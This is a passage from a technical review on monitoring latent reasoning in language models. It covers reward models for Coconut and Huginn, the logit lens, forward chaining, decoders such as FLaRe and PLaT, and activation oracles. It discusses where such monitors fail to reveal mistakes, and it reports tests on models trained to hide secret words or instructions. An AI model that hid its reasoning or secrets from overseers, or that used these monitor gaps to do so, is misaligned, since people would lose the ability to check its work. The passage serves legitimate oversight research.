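A classifier trained on multiple-choice questions about everyday life has had no chance to learn that 24 − 9 isn't 13. It has more likely learned some general sign that the reasoning is going wrong. When Du and colleagues plotted 100 sampled trajectories for one problem, the right ones tended to stay close together and the wrong ones were more scattered, which may be the kind of sign it learned. Such a sign would be useful for choosing between answers, and might even be useful for warning that a mistake had occurred, but it wouldn't identify the mistake.

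The sign also appears in models with no latent reasoning. Du and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on four ordinary language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, treating each layer as a thinking step. The AUC on GSM8K was between 0.851 and 0.868, close to Huginn's 0.884. Selection helped even more here, raising Llama-2-7B from 22.3% to 38.9%, compared with 27.5% for a majority vote. To make the models' answers vary, they put a different worked example in the prompt for each attempt, so the classifier may partly be detecting which examples were helpful. Still, the results suggest that hidden states in many language models, with or without latent reasoning, carry information about whether the output is right, but this doesn't mean that anyone can grade the steps of latent reasoning.

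### Reward models for Coconut

Wang and colleagues tested something closer to process supervision. Their process reward model scores each of Coconut's six latent thoughts, while an outcome reward model gives one score to each attempt. Both are copies of Coconut with small scoring networks added on top. The process reward model learns the hard and soft rollout labels together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y^{\text{hard}}, \hat y^{\text{hard}}) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}(y^{\text{soft}}, \hat y^{\text{soft}})$$

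The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, and the second is the squared error on the success rate. Wang and colleagues then used each score to choose among $N$ attempts at every GSM8K test question. The ceiling in the table is the share of questions with at least one correct attempt, which a perfect scorer would reach. All figures are percentages.

| $N$ | Majority vote | Process model, hard score | Process model, soft score | Outcome model | Ceiling |
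|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 | 31.08 |
| 4 | 31.61 | 32.45 | 32.37 | 32.15 | 38.67 |
| 8 | 31.24 | 33.06 | 32.52 | 31.46 | 41.02 |
| 16 | 32.15 | 33.36 | 32.37 | 32.37 | 42.61 |
| 32 | 32.15 | 32.83 | 33.28 | 31.39 | 44.43 |

The best result, 33.36% with 16 attempts, is 440 right answers out of 1,319. A single attempt gets 410, a majority vote gets 424, and a perfect scorer would get 562. The reward model therefore gained 30 of the 152 right answers that a perfect scorer would add to a single attempt's total. This may slightly overstate its performance, since 33.36% is the highest of 15 results from three scores at five sample sizes. Doubling the attempts to 32 raised the perfect scorer's result but lowered the hard score's result to 32.83%.

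Majority voting does badly because Coconut often repeats the same mistake. On average, 9.84 of 32 attempts were right, while the most common wrong answer appeared 15.88 times. This makes a good scorer more valuable, because it could pick a right answer even when a wrong one is more common.

To see why the scores helped so little, Wang and colleagues tested the reward models as classifiers on 3,014 new trajectories. The process reward model classified 9,478 of the 18,084 steps as good, and 41.6% of those had a positive label, compared with 28.2% of all steps. This is better than chance, but the model's overall accuracy was 63%, and classifying every step as bad would have given 72%. Part of the problem is the threshold. Wang and colleagues trained on equal numbers of good and bad steps, which tends to make a model accept too many when most steps are bad. A stricter threshold would probably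 raise precision but reject more good steps. It would not change the ranking of attempts, which was also poor.

The outcome reward model seems to classify better than the process reward model. It accepted 75.8% of the right trajectories and 26.7% of the wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75, compared with about 0.67 by the same calculation for the process reward model's judgements of steps. An AUC of 0.75 is close to what Du and colleagues report for Huginn on GSM8K when the classifier reads only the first ten tokens. Yet using the outcome reward model to choose between trajectories improved accuracy by at most 1.3 points. A scorer that had mainly learned which questions are hard for Coconut would produce this pattern, because it would classify trajectories from different questions fairly well but be little help in choosing between attempts at the same question. Wang and colleagues'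 figures are also pooled across questions, so they can't rule this out.

Scoring individual steps also showed little benefit. Wang and colleagues tried ranking attempts by the score of the last thought, the lowest score, the highest score and the average. With hard labels and 16 attempts, the results ranged only from 32.37% to 33.36%, and ranking by the last thought's score did best. If the process reward model could reliably spot a fatal step, ranking by the lowest score should have done clearly better than the other methods.

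### Do right and wrong thoughts look different?

Wang and colleagues suspected that Coconut's thoughts don't differ enough for a reward model to learn from. They measured how evenly the vectors spread across their 768 dimensions, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even, and got 0.0134 for thoughts with positive labels and 0.0130 for the rest. A measure of how far each vector concentrates its values in a few dimensions gave 0.21 and 0.22. They also plotted the thoughts with t-SNE, which reduces vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together, and found the good and bad ones completely intermixed. The plot's two clear clusters came from Coconut's use of two thoughts for each written step it replaces and were unrelated to correctness.

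The paths between thoughts were nearly as similar for right and wrong trajectories. Wang and colleagues compared how far each trajectory spreads around its centre, how sharply it bends, how similar neighbouring thoughts are and how directly it travels from start to finish. Only the spread differed significantly across the whole test set, at 19.81 for right trajectories and 19.39 for wrong ones, which is a small difference compared with the variation within each group. The gap was much larger, 20.72 against 18.55, among trajectories where the process reward model had judged every step correctly. Wang and colleagues say that right trajectories are more concentrated, but by their own definition a larger number means more spread out. Because they selected this group by the reward model's success, the gap may only show what the reward model was responding to.

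They conclude that Coconut's training lacks the right inductive biases, meaning built-in pressure towards certain kinds of solution. They propose training the model to separate good reasoning from bad, for instance with contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing examples. On this view, a reward model can't grade latent steps until the model producing them has been trained to make good and bad steps distinguishable.

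The measurements don't quite prove it. Two groups of vectors can have the same overall spread and still lie on opposite sides of a line, which is all a classifier needs. A t-SNE plot can fail to show this separation, particularly if the vectors differ far more between questions than between right and wrong attempts at the same question. The reward models' weak performance is stronger evidence than the geometry, because training had some chance of finding such a line if one existed.

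Du and colleagues seem to contradict this by reporting that right and wrong trajectories diverge visibly in Huginn. But the plots aren't comparable, because each of theirs shows many attempts at a single problem, while Wang and colleagues' plot shows thoughts from the whole test set. Du and colleagues did find differences across whole datasets on four other measures. One was the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions the vectors use, which was consistently lower for right answers. It can't exceed the number of tokens in the answer, however, so some of the difference could come from Huginn writing longer answers when it is wrong.

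### LatentRM and the contrastive loss

You et al. apply contrastive learning to the reward model instead of the reasoning model. Their LatentRM is another copy of Coconut with a scoring layer on top. It takes the question $x$ and the thoughts so far, and gives the latest thought a score $r_t = g_\phi(x, h_{1:t})$. A trajectory's score is the sum of its six thought scores.

The difference is in the training. At each step $t$, the loss compares all $N$ candidate thoughts for the same question by turning their scores into shares that add up to 1:

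$$p_t^{(n)} = \frac{\exp(r_t^{(n)})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(r_t^{(m)})}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \sum_{n=1}^{N} y_t^{(n)} \log p_t^{(n)}$$

The label $y_t^{(n)}$ is the soft rollout label. The loss is lowest when each candidate thought's share of the total score matches its share of the candidates' summed success rates. If two thoughts lead to the right answer 80% and 30% of the time, their ideal shares are 0.73 and 0.27.

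LatentRM can't reduce this loss by raising every candidate's score equally when a question is easy. Adding the same number $c$ to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, so the shares don't change. The model can reduce the loss only by ranking the candidates for the same question better.

Ordinary cross-entropy, by contrast, can leave very little training signal for comparing thoughts on the same question, which is the comparison that matters in selection. Suppose two thoughts on an easy question have success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, and two on a hard question have 0.2 and 0.1. A model that predicts 0.85 for both easy-question thoughts and 0.15 for both hard-question thoughts can't tell either pair apart, yet it achieves 96% of the possible improvement in cross-entropy over predicting 0.5 for everything. You et al. also dropped training problems whose trajectories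 were all right or all wrong, since these have nothing to compare.

They tested these choices by removing them one at a time. GSM8K-Hard uses the same problems as GSM8K with larger numbers.

| Method | GSM8K (%) | GSM8K-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LatentRM | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| Cross-entropy instead of the contrastive loss | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| Labels from the final answer instead of rollouts | 30.7 | 6.0 |
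| Untrained scoring layer | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.6 | 6.1 |

The paper's text and its label for LatentRM's own result give the number of candidates for these results as eight, but the caption gives 32. Eight is more likely because the paper elsewhere reports 34.5% for LatentRM with four candidates.

LatentRM beats a majority vote on GSM8K by 1.8 points, or about 24 questions, and this gain depends on both the loss and the rollouts. When trained with cross-entropy, the reward model did no better than the vote, and when its labels were copied from the final answer instead of derived from rollouts, it did clearly worse.

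The comparison with an untrained scoring layer greatly overstates how much LatentRM helps. An untrained layer chooses more or less at random, so its 28.9% is roughly the accuracy of one attempt with dropout on. Coconut scores 34.0% in a single run with dropout off. Most of LatentRM's 6.5-point gain over the untrained layer therefore only recovers accuracy lost to dropout, and its gain over running Coconut once without dropout is 1.4 points. With four candidates, that gain is 0.5 points, from 34.0% to 34.5%, while a perfect scorer would have reached 46.7%.

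You et al. claim that Coconut with several attempts outperforms written reasoning on the same GPT-2 model, but this is true only of its ceiling, the accuracy it would reach if a correct attempt were chosen whenever there was one. A single written solution is 42.9% accurate and took 0.4 seconds on their hardware, while generating and scoring 32 latent attempts took 1.7 seconds. When the number of thoughts varied between four and six, using LatentRM to choose among 16 attempts also raised accuracy, from 32.4% to 34.0%.

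An experiment with beam search tests the scores of individual steps more directly. In beam search, the model extends several partial trajectories at once and keeps only the most promising ones after each thought. Reliable step scores should help the search drop bad paths early. For the same amount of computation, beam search with LatentRM did about as well as best-of-N on GSM8K and on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. It did worse on GSM8K-Hard, which You and colleagues attribute to noisy scores in the early steps. So even with the better loss, LatentRM seems to work best when it adds up its scores over a complete trajectory.

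### Why the results differ

The table puts the selection results side by side, as percentages. Dashes mark figures that aren't available for that number of attempts.

| Reward model | Test | Attempts | No selection | Majority vote | With selection | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn classifier | SVAMP | 20 | 51.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 | 54.6 |
| Huginn classifier | GSM8K | 20 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 38.5 | – |
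| Coconut process reward model | GSM8K | 16 | 31.1 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 42.6 |
| LatentRM on Coconut | GSM8K | 4 | 34.0 | – | 34.5 | 46.7 |
| LatentRM on Coconut | GSM8K | 8 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 35.4 | – |

The two studies of Coconut report similar results but describe them differently. Wang and colleagues' process reward model beat a majority vote by 1.2 points, a gain they call marginal, while You and colleagues call LatentRM's 1.8-point gain effective. Both fell far short of the ceiling. The small difference between them could come from the loss function, since LatentRM lost its advantage on GSM8K when it used cross-entropy. It could also come from the training data. Wang and colleagues used far fewer completions per thought, and removing repeated answers left them with an average of only 1.32 trajectories per problem. At least two-thirds of their problems therefore had only one trajectory left,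 so the reward model could not learn from those problems how to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same question.

Du and colleagues got the largest gain with their classifier for Huginn, even though they used cross-entropy and copied their labels from the final answer, the two choices that You and colleagues found harmful. The loss and the labels therefore can't explain why Huginn's classifier did better.

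The source of randomness is a more plausible explanation. Huginn starts from a random state in normal use, whereas Coconut has to run with dropout on, which lowers its accuracy. Dropout also continues after the thought being scored, so an attempt can later go wrong in ways that can't be predicted from that thought. But this shouldn't affect the sixth thought if the model always writes its most probable answer, because dropout is off by then. Ranking by the last thought was barely better than ranking by the average of all six, which suggests that unpredictable noise isn't the main obstacle.

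Coconut's answers vary plenty, as its ceilings show, but its reward models can't make use of that variety, so a shortage of right answers to choose from doesn't explain their failure either. Huginn's answers vary much less, at least on SVAMP, where only 6% of questions had both right and wrong answers. Variety still matters within Huginn. With 16 passes instead of 32, its answers varied more, and selection raised GSM8K accuracy to 43.4%.

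Architecture is harder to separate from size. Huginn's loop can't be essential, because Du and colleagues' classifier worked about as well on ordinary models. But every model they tested has at least 3.5 billion parameters, while Coconut's has 124 million. The classifier for Huginn is several times larger than Coconut. A reward model built from Coconut has to recognize arithmetic mistakes using a copy of the small network that made them, and that network may not be capable enough. Testing Du and colleagues' classifier on Coconut, or LatentRM on a model with billions of parameters, would help separate the effects of size and architecture. You and colleagues tried dropout on models with up to four billion parameters, but reported only the ceilings, not the results of choosing with a reward model.

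I think the most likely explanation is that the scorers read different things, if only because the difference is so large. LatentRM and the process reward model from Wang and colleagues read six vectors that Coconut produces before it writes any of its answer. Du and colleagues' Huginn classifier reads 32 passes for every token of a finished answer, which on GSM8K probably includes written working. Restricting it to the first ten tokens removed much of its advantage on GSM8K. This made almost no difference on SVAMP, but the answers there are short and the AUC mostly reflects the question. Training the classifier on states from before the answer begins could test this explanation, as could comparing it with a reward model that reads only the question and the written answer.

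### A separate reward model for every reasoning model

A reward model for text can grade solutions from any model that writes in a language it can process. A supervisor can therefore choose a grader that is stronger than the reasoning model or comes from a different developer, and can keep using it when the reasoning model changes. A latent reward model allows none of this because it is tied to the model whose latent steps it was trained to score. Du and colleagues gave each language model its own classifier, with a matching vector size, and reported transfer results only between datasets, not between models.

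Replacing Huginn or Coconut with a new model would therefore mean sampling new trajectories, labelling them and training a new reward model. Further training of the same model could also cause errors in scoring, because its vectors may shift away from those the reward model was trained on. A reward model that starts as a copy of the reasoning model may also share its mistakes. If Coconut consistently computes 24 − 9 as 13, a reward model that starts with the same weights has to learn from the labels that this is wrong, without a written line to check.

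## Can latent steps be read through the model's own vocabulary?

A reward model gives a latent thought a number but doesn't show what is wrong with it. If a supervisor could translate the thought into words, people could check the claim themselves. The cheapest translator is already inside the model. To write a word, a language model compares its last hidden state with a stored vector for every word in its vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest probabilities. Vocabulary projection applies the same calculation to a latent thought:

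$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_t)\big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the thought, LN is the model's final normalization step, and $W_U$ is its output matrix, with one row for each token. $p$ gives every token a probability, and a researcher reads the few most probable tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, traces the technique to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist, who called it the logit lens.

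The method needs no training, but it assumes that hidden states use the same vector space as the output vocabulary. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, this assumption often holds for the main stream of vectors between layers, but is less reliable for components inside a layer or for models whose representations rotate from one layer to the next. The method suits Coconut and CODI because their thoughts come from the top layer, which normally produces the next written word. Even in these models, each row of the output matrix stands for a single token, so the list can't show a long number in full or an idea that has no one-word name.

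### A problem about puzzles

Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example from Coconut with GPT-2. Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and the question is how long she spends on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The reference solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The table shows the projection at seven successive positions. Coconut fed the model's outputs at the first six positions back in as latent thoughts.

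| Position | Top-ranked word | Some others in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (answer marker) | 3, 10, 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 20, 300 |
| 3 | (end-of-text marker) | whereas, plus |
| 4 | (answer marker) | 5, 8, 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 44, 4 |
| 6 | (answer marker) | 30 |
| 7 | 70 | 74, 370 |

The three results take the top rank in the same order as in the reference solution. The numbers that produce each result also tend to appear before it, as 3 and 10 do before 30, and 5 and 8 before 40. The table doesn't reliably show whether the model added or multiplied. "Plus" appears at position 3, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that arithmetic operators rarely appear in these lists, so a reader has to infer them.

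### Which tasks need the thoughts?

A supervisor gains little from reading thoughts that the model could do without. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether models needed their latent thoughts by stopping the reasoning after zero to five of the six thoughts and comparing the answer with the one the model gave after all six. For models that reason in text, they removed whole written steps. They used GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K with solutions written as bare equations, and two sets of logic puzzles about invented categories, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The table gives the average percentage of its reasoning that each model needed before its answer stopped changing.

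| Base model | Task | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GSM8k-Aug | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-2 | PrOntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| GPT-2 | ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8k-Aug | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PrOntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models' answers were nearly always fixed before the first latent thought. Replacing every thought with the average thought for its position changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On GSM8k-Aug, the same replacement lowered Coconut's accuracy by 26.0 points with GPT-2 and 5.8 points with Llama. It lowered CODI's accuracy by 31.5 points with GPT-2 and 25.0 points with Llama.

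Latent models still do well on ProsQA. Coconut with GPT-2 scored 98.0%, compared with 76.0% for a model trained to answer immediately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute the gap to training, since the latent models learn from worked solutions and the immediate-answer model doesn't. They tested this by training each model to answer immediately, after latent thoughts, or after written steps. With Coconut's kind of latent reasoning, these models scored the same on ProsQA with or without latent thoughts, at 94.2% for GPT-2 and 99.8% for Llama. PrOntoQA also has a shortcut. Always moving to whichever category belongs to the most other categories solves every puzzle in it without logic or search.

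In ProsQA, Coconut's probability concentrates on one category, which Hao and colleagues interpreted as a sign of search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that this category is the model's final answer, which suggests that the model commits early. They therefore tried to read the thoughts only on GSM8k-Aug. Even there, latent thoughts changed the accuracy of the three-way models by between −2.4 and +5.9 points compared with answering immediately, so a supervisor would have to check how much each model depends on its thoughts.

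### Searching for a known solution

To read thoughts in bulk, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a search that works backwards from the answer. It checks the ten top-ranked words at each position and, for each step of a solution, looks for the input numbers at positions before the result. A solution counts as found only if the search locates every step. They ran it on 1,194 test problems, each with up to ten acceptable solutions.

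| What the search looked for | Models | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| An acceptable solution, when the model was right, using only numbers in the thoughts | Coconut with GPT-2 | 65% |
| | The other three | 8–17% |
| The same, also allowing numbers from the question | Coconut with GPT-2 | 93% |
| | The other three | 65–71% |
| An acceptable solution, when the model was wrong, allowing numbers from the question | All four | 24–36% |
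| Any of five solutions taken from other problems | All four | 2–8% |

Coconut with GPT-2 stores both the inputs and the results of its steps. The other models mostly store results, so the search has to take the inputs from the question. This makes the test easier, because a two-step problem has only one intermediate number to find. Longer solutions were harder to recover even when the answer was right. The recovery rate for Coconut with GPT-2 fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones, and for CODI with GPT-2 it fell from 85% to 20%.

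Some of these failures come from the reading method. In one problem, Coconut merged two additions into one, a valid solution that wasn't on the list. In another, it seems to have stored 30% as "30", where the reference solution has 30/100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore regard their rates as a lower bound. The ten-word limit probably hurts CODI with Llama most, because it takes that model's top 5,000 words to cover at least 90% of the probability on a typical problem, while the top ten are enough for the other three models.

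The low rate for solutions from other problems shows that ten words per position don't contain just any solution by chance. But those solutions mostly involve different numbers. A wrong solution to the same problem would be a harder test, since a supervisor needs to distinguish the solution the model followed from similar ones it didn't.

The results for wrong answers suggest the search would often fail that test. In one problem, Bailey starts with some money, receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. She started with 100 − 40 = 60 dollars, but Coconut's answer was 140. Its top-ranked numbers included 40 and then 140, so it seems to have added where it should have subtracted. A person reading only the top ranks could find the mistake. But the search found the correct solution, because 60 was also among the ten top-ranked words where the model wrote its answer.

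The gap in success rate between right and wrong answers is also weaker evidence about the thoughts than it seems, because the search begins by checking that the correct answer is in the top ten at the answer position. Every right prediction passes this check, but only 46.5% to 56.0% of wrong ones do, depending on the model. The search succeeds on 24–36% of all wrong predictions, which is somewhere between 43% and 77% of the wrong predictions that pass. In many of these, the thoughts contain a correct solution that the model didn't use.

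### Reading without an answer key

Outside a test set, a supervisor has no reference solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe propose a second method, forward chaining, that builds a solution from the thoughts. It assumes that the highest-ranked whole number at a position is the result of a step, then lists every way to get that result by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two or three available numbers. These numbers can come from the question, earlier results or the top-ranked words at an earlier position. To choose between the candidates, the method changes a number in the question, runs the model again and checks whether the result changes as each candidate predicts.

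In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. In CODI with Llama, the third latent position decodes to 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | Prediction from 22 − 5 | Prediction from 5 + 22 − 10 | Number at CODI's third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
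| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The method ends up with 22 − 5 = 17, then 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, the same steps as the reference solution.

The test used 460 problems in which every number is different and fits in one token. When Coconut with GPT-2 answered correctly, forward chaining found a verified solution 93% of the time if each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, 84% if it had to pass two, and 67% if it had to pass all three. The stricter figures are more informative because even the wrong candidate for Ali's medals passes one check. When the model answered incorrectly, the rate was up to 62 percentage points lower.

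The two CODI models' rates were within 8 points of each other, but Coconut's rate was as much as 49 points lower with Llama than with GPT-2. If a gap that large occurred among correct predictions, the rate with Llama would be below half. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary that a verified solution exists for most correct predictions but only a minority of incorrect ones may therefore not hold for every model at every standard.

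Forward chaining also works only on tasks where each step has a single result that follows from its inputs, the possible operations are few, and the results are easy to tell apart. In a logic puzzle where every step ends in "true" or "false", many steps would share the same result, so a decoded result wouldn't identify the step it came from.

### When the reader finds nothing

This method recovers latent steps least often when the model's answer is wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs to read them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that a model may skip steps when it gets a problem wrong, leaving the solution incomplete. The method is also partly responsible, because forward chaining considers only correct arithmetic.

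Suppose a latent model makes Maya's mistake from the pencil problem, and its thoughts decode to 24, 13 and 23. Forward chaining can derive 24 as 4 × 6 and 23 as 13 + 10, but it can't derive 13 from 24 − 9, which is 15. It may find 4 + 9 instead, but that explanation should fail once the numbers in the question change, which would leave the supervisor with no explanation for the second step.

The gap is in the right place, so it could count against that step. But a decimal, a long number or a merged step can also leave a gap. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report how often the method verifies whole solutions, but don't test whether the gaps fall on the faulty steps. Mistakes like Bailey's are easier to read because the arithmetic is correct and only the plan is wrong. For these, "verified" means the thoughts encode the solution, and someone still has to judge whether the solution makes sense.

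Failure to read the latent steps looks more promising as a warning about the whole answer. The outcome reward model that Wang, Vu and colleagues trained for Coconut accepted right trajectories 49 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Forward chaining reached a gap of up to 62 points without training, but on a different and more carefully chosen set of problems.

But both results compare attempts at different questions. Long problems are harder to answer and their solutions are harder to read, so an unreadable solution may only mean that the question was hard. A supervisor that treated every failure of the backward search as a warning would have flagged 62% of the correct answers that Coconut with GPT-2 gave to five-step problems.

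Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the solutions they recover. Changing the question shows that a number in a thought depends on the question, but it doesn't show that the answer depends on that number. They also warn that their models may be readable only because they learned from written solutions. If a model learns latent reasoning during pretraining, its training may not push it to store numbers in a form the output layer can decode. Lu and colleagues found that in Huginn, which learned this way, projections onto the vocabulary became less meaningful with more passes.

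### Models trained with a text decoder

Some researchers build a text decoder into the system rather than rely on the latent steps happening to be readable. This decoder helps shape the vectors during training, whereas a verbalizer learns to describe vectors that an existing model produces.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) describes such a system, called FLaRe. An encoder compresses a solution written as equations into eight vectors, and the decoder learns to write the solution back from them. A separate reasoning model then learns to produce similar vectors from the question by refining random noise over 20 steps, a technique called flow matching. It writes its answer from the question and the finished vectors. The decoder plays no part in writing the answer. In the tests below, it doesn't see the question, so it can't solve the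 problem on its own. The eight vectors hold the solution jointly, so a supervisor gets separate lines of text but no separate vector for each line.

Ouali and colleagues first measured how often they could read every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order. They read the decoded text for FLaRe and the top-ranked word at each position for the other models. All the models used Llama-3.2-1B. One of them, PCCoT, revises its latent thoughts together over several rounds instead of producing them one at a time.

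Ouali and colleagues then tested whether the model's answers follow the reasoning they had decoded, using pairs of problems that differ by one number. In one problem, Ann is 9, her brother is twice her age, and the question is how old he will be in 3 years, which is 21. In the second problem Ann is 8, so her brother is 16 and will be 19. They ran the model on the second problem, saved its latent thought, and used it to replace the model's latent thought on the first. If the model then answers 19, its answer follows the swapped-in thought, but if it answers 21, it has probably worked from the question.

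The first column of the table gives the results of the reading test on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. The other columns cover pairs in which the change affects an intermediate result, such as the brother's age. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Reference results readable in order | Twin's results readable in the thought | Answer follows the twin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe, first stage | 46.0 | 81.0 | 44.1 | 40.5 |
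| FLaRe, after self-training | 48.6 | 81.5 | 44.1 | 41.8 |
| CODI | 38.5 | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 |
| PCCoT | 7.8 | 32.7 | 34.9 | 13.5 |
| Coconut | 19.1 | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |

Random numbers passed the reading test at most 0.3% of the time, and a model with six blank pauses instead of thoughts passed 3.8% of the time. The scores for Coconut and CODI are lower than in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's search partly because Ouali and colleagues read only the top-ranked word and included problems that the models got wrong. Their test is also stricter for FLaRe, whose text must contain exact values and the right final answer, so the 48.6% measures only how well correct reasoning can be read.

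Coconut and CODI fail the paired test in opposite ways. Coconut's thoughts often show the twin's results, but its answers rarely follow them. This fits the small loss Dilgren and Wiegreffe found when they replaced the thoughts of the same Llama version with averages. A supervisor reading these thoughts would be grading numbers that mostly don't affect the answer. CODI's answers follow the twin much more often, but the twin's results are readable in only about 40% of those cases, so the model is using information that the projection misses.

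FLaRe does better on both counts. When its answer follows the twin, the decoded text contains the twin's results about 95% of the time. On another 40% of pairs, however, the text contains the twin's results but the answer isn't the twin's. Ouali and colleagues explain that the thought usually goes wrong after the intermediate result. A supervisor would need the text to show that later mistake too, but the test checks only for the twin's correct values.

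The decoder may hide the model's mistakes. FLaRe's decoded solutions reach the right answer on 62.6% of problems, while the model's own answers are right on 59.1%. So on at least 3.5% of problems, a supervisor would read a solution with the right answer when the model's own answer was wrong. Ouali and colleagues say that the decoder can turn a slightly faulty thought into a well-formed solution. The decoder has three times as many parameters as the reasoning model and learned from correct solutions, so it might write 24 − 9 = 15 even if the reasoning model went on to use 13.

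Training can also change how much the answer depends on the thought. Among pairs in which FLaRe solves both problems unaided, its answer followed the twin's thought 91.4% of the time after the first stage. This fell to 76.1% after further training on its own thoughts, chosen by whether their decoded answers were right, although accuracy rose. The comparable figure is 68.4% for CODI and 19.2% for Coconut, while a model given the twin's written steps followed them 99.9% of the time.

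PLaT, by Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, comes closer to giving each latent state its own text. A planner produces a chain of latent states $S_1, S_2, \dots$ from the question $x$, and a separate decoder turns each state into a fragment of up to eight tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{N} p_D\big(y_k \mid S_k(x)\big)$$

In the main version, the decoder sees only the current state when it writes fragment $y_k$, so it can't use the question or earlier fragments to fill in missing information. The text never goes back to the planner, so a supervisor can read any state without disturbing the reasoning. But if a fragment contains 24 − 9 = 13, correcting the text to 15 wouldn't change the later states. The eight-token cuts can also fall in the middle of an equation, so a fragment isn't always a step that someone could grade.

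A single state can also produce several different fragments. Wang, Peng and colleagues sampled ten readouts for each GSM8K test problem and found an average of 4.6 distinct fragments per state, of which a language model judged 4.3 compatible with the reference solution. In one problem, the most probable readout gave the answer as −10, while another sample from the same state gave the correct answer, 10. A grade for one fragment therefore might not apply to another fragment sampled from the same state.

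The fragments are also judged faulty less often than the answers are wrong. If about 6% of fragments are faulty and a problem has about four states, roughly a quarter of solutions should contain a fault. Yet on its first sample PLaT got at least 60% of GSM8K problems wrong with every base model tested. The comparison is rough because the 6% counts each distinct fragment once, however often it appears, but it suggests that the judge would find no fault in the text accompanying many wrong answers. Wang, Peng and colleagues say that PLaT's usefulness for auditing has not been verified, and warn that a fluent readout may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

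## Can a trained translator put hidden thoughts into words?

FLaRe and PLaT come with their own text decoders. For a model that has none, a supervisor can use vocabulary projection or train a verbalizer, which describes the hidden vectors in full sentences. In principle, a verbalizer could report that the model working on Maya's pencils has subtracted 9 from 24 and got 13. Since late 2025, researchers have developed two main verbalizer designs, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders. The main tests of both used vectors taken from inside ordinary text models as they processed words, so the results are only indirect evidence about the latent thoughts of Coconut, CODI or Huginn.

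### Asking questions about a vector

An activation oracle answers questions about another model's hidden vectors, called activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by fine-tuning a copy of the model being inspected, as described in *Activation Oracles*.

To use the oracle, a researcher first runs the subject model on some text and saves its vectors from one layer. The researcher then writes a prompt for the oracle that names the layer, includes a placeholder for each saved vector, and ends with a question, such as whether a film review is positive. The saved vectors enter the oracle at an early layer:

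$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own vector at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the saved vector. Dividing $v_i$ by its own length and multiplying by the length of $h_i$ makes it as long as $h_i$, so vectors from different layers reach the oracle with similar lengths. The oracle then writes its answer without seeing the text that the subject model read.

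Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples from three kinds of task. In the first, the oracle answered questions about an instruction the subject model was following, such as to act like a pirate. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets. In the third, it received up to 20 vectors and predicted up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This third task needs no labels and works with any text. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

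Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo task, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another task, Llama-3.3-70B decoded and followed a scrambled instruction without revealing it. The oracle described the instruction correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles also did at least as well as the best method that only prompts the subject model.

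Because the secret never appears in the text, an oracle can't pass these tests by summarizing what the model read. Other tests lack this safeguard. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites research by Li and colleagues showing that the text alone is enough to solve existing verbalizer benchmarks, and that verbalizers' output often reflects their own knowledge instead of the subject model's. The second finding would be a serious problem for arithmetic, because if a latent thought contains 24, 9 and the wrong result 13, an oracle asked for the result could do the subtraction itself and answer 15.

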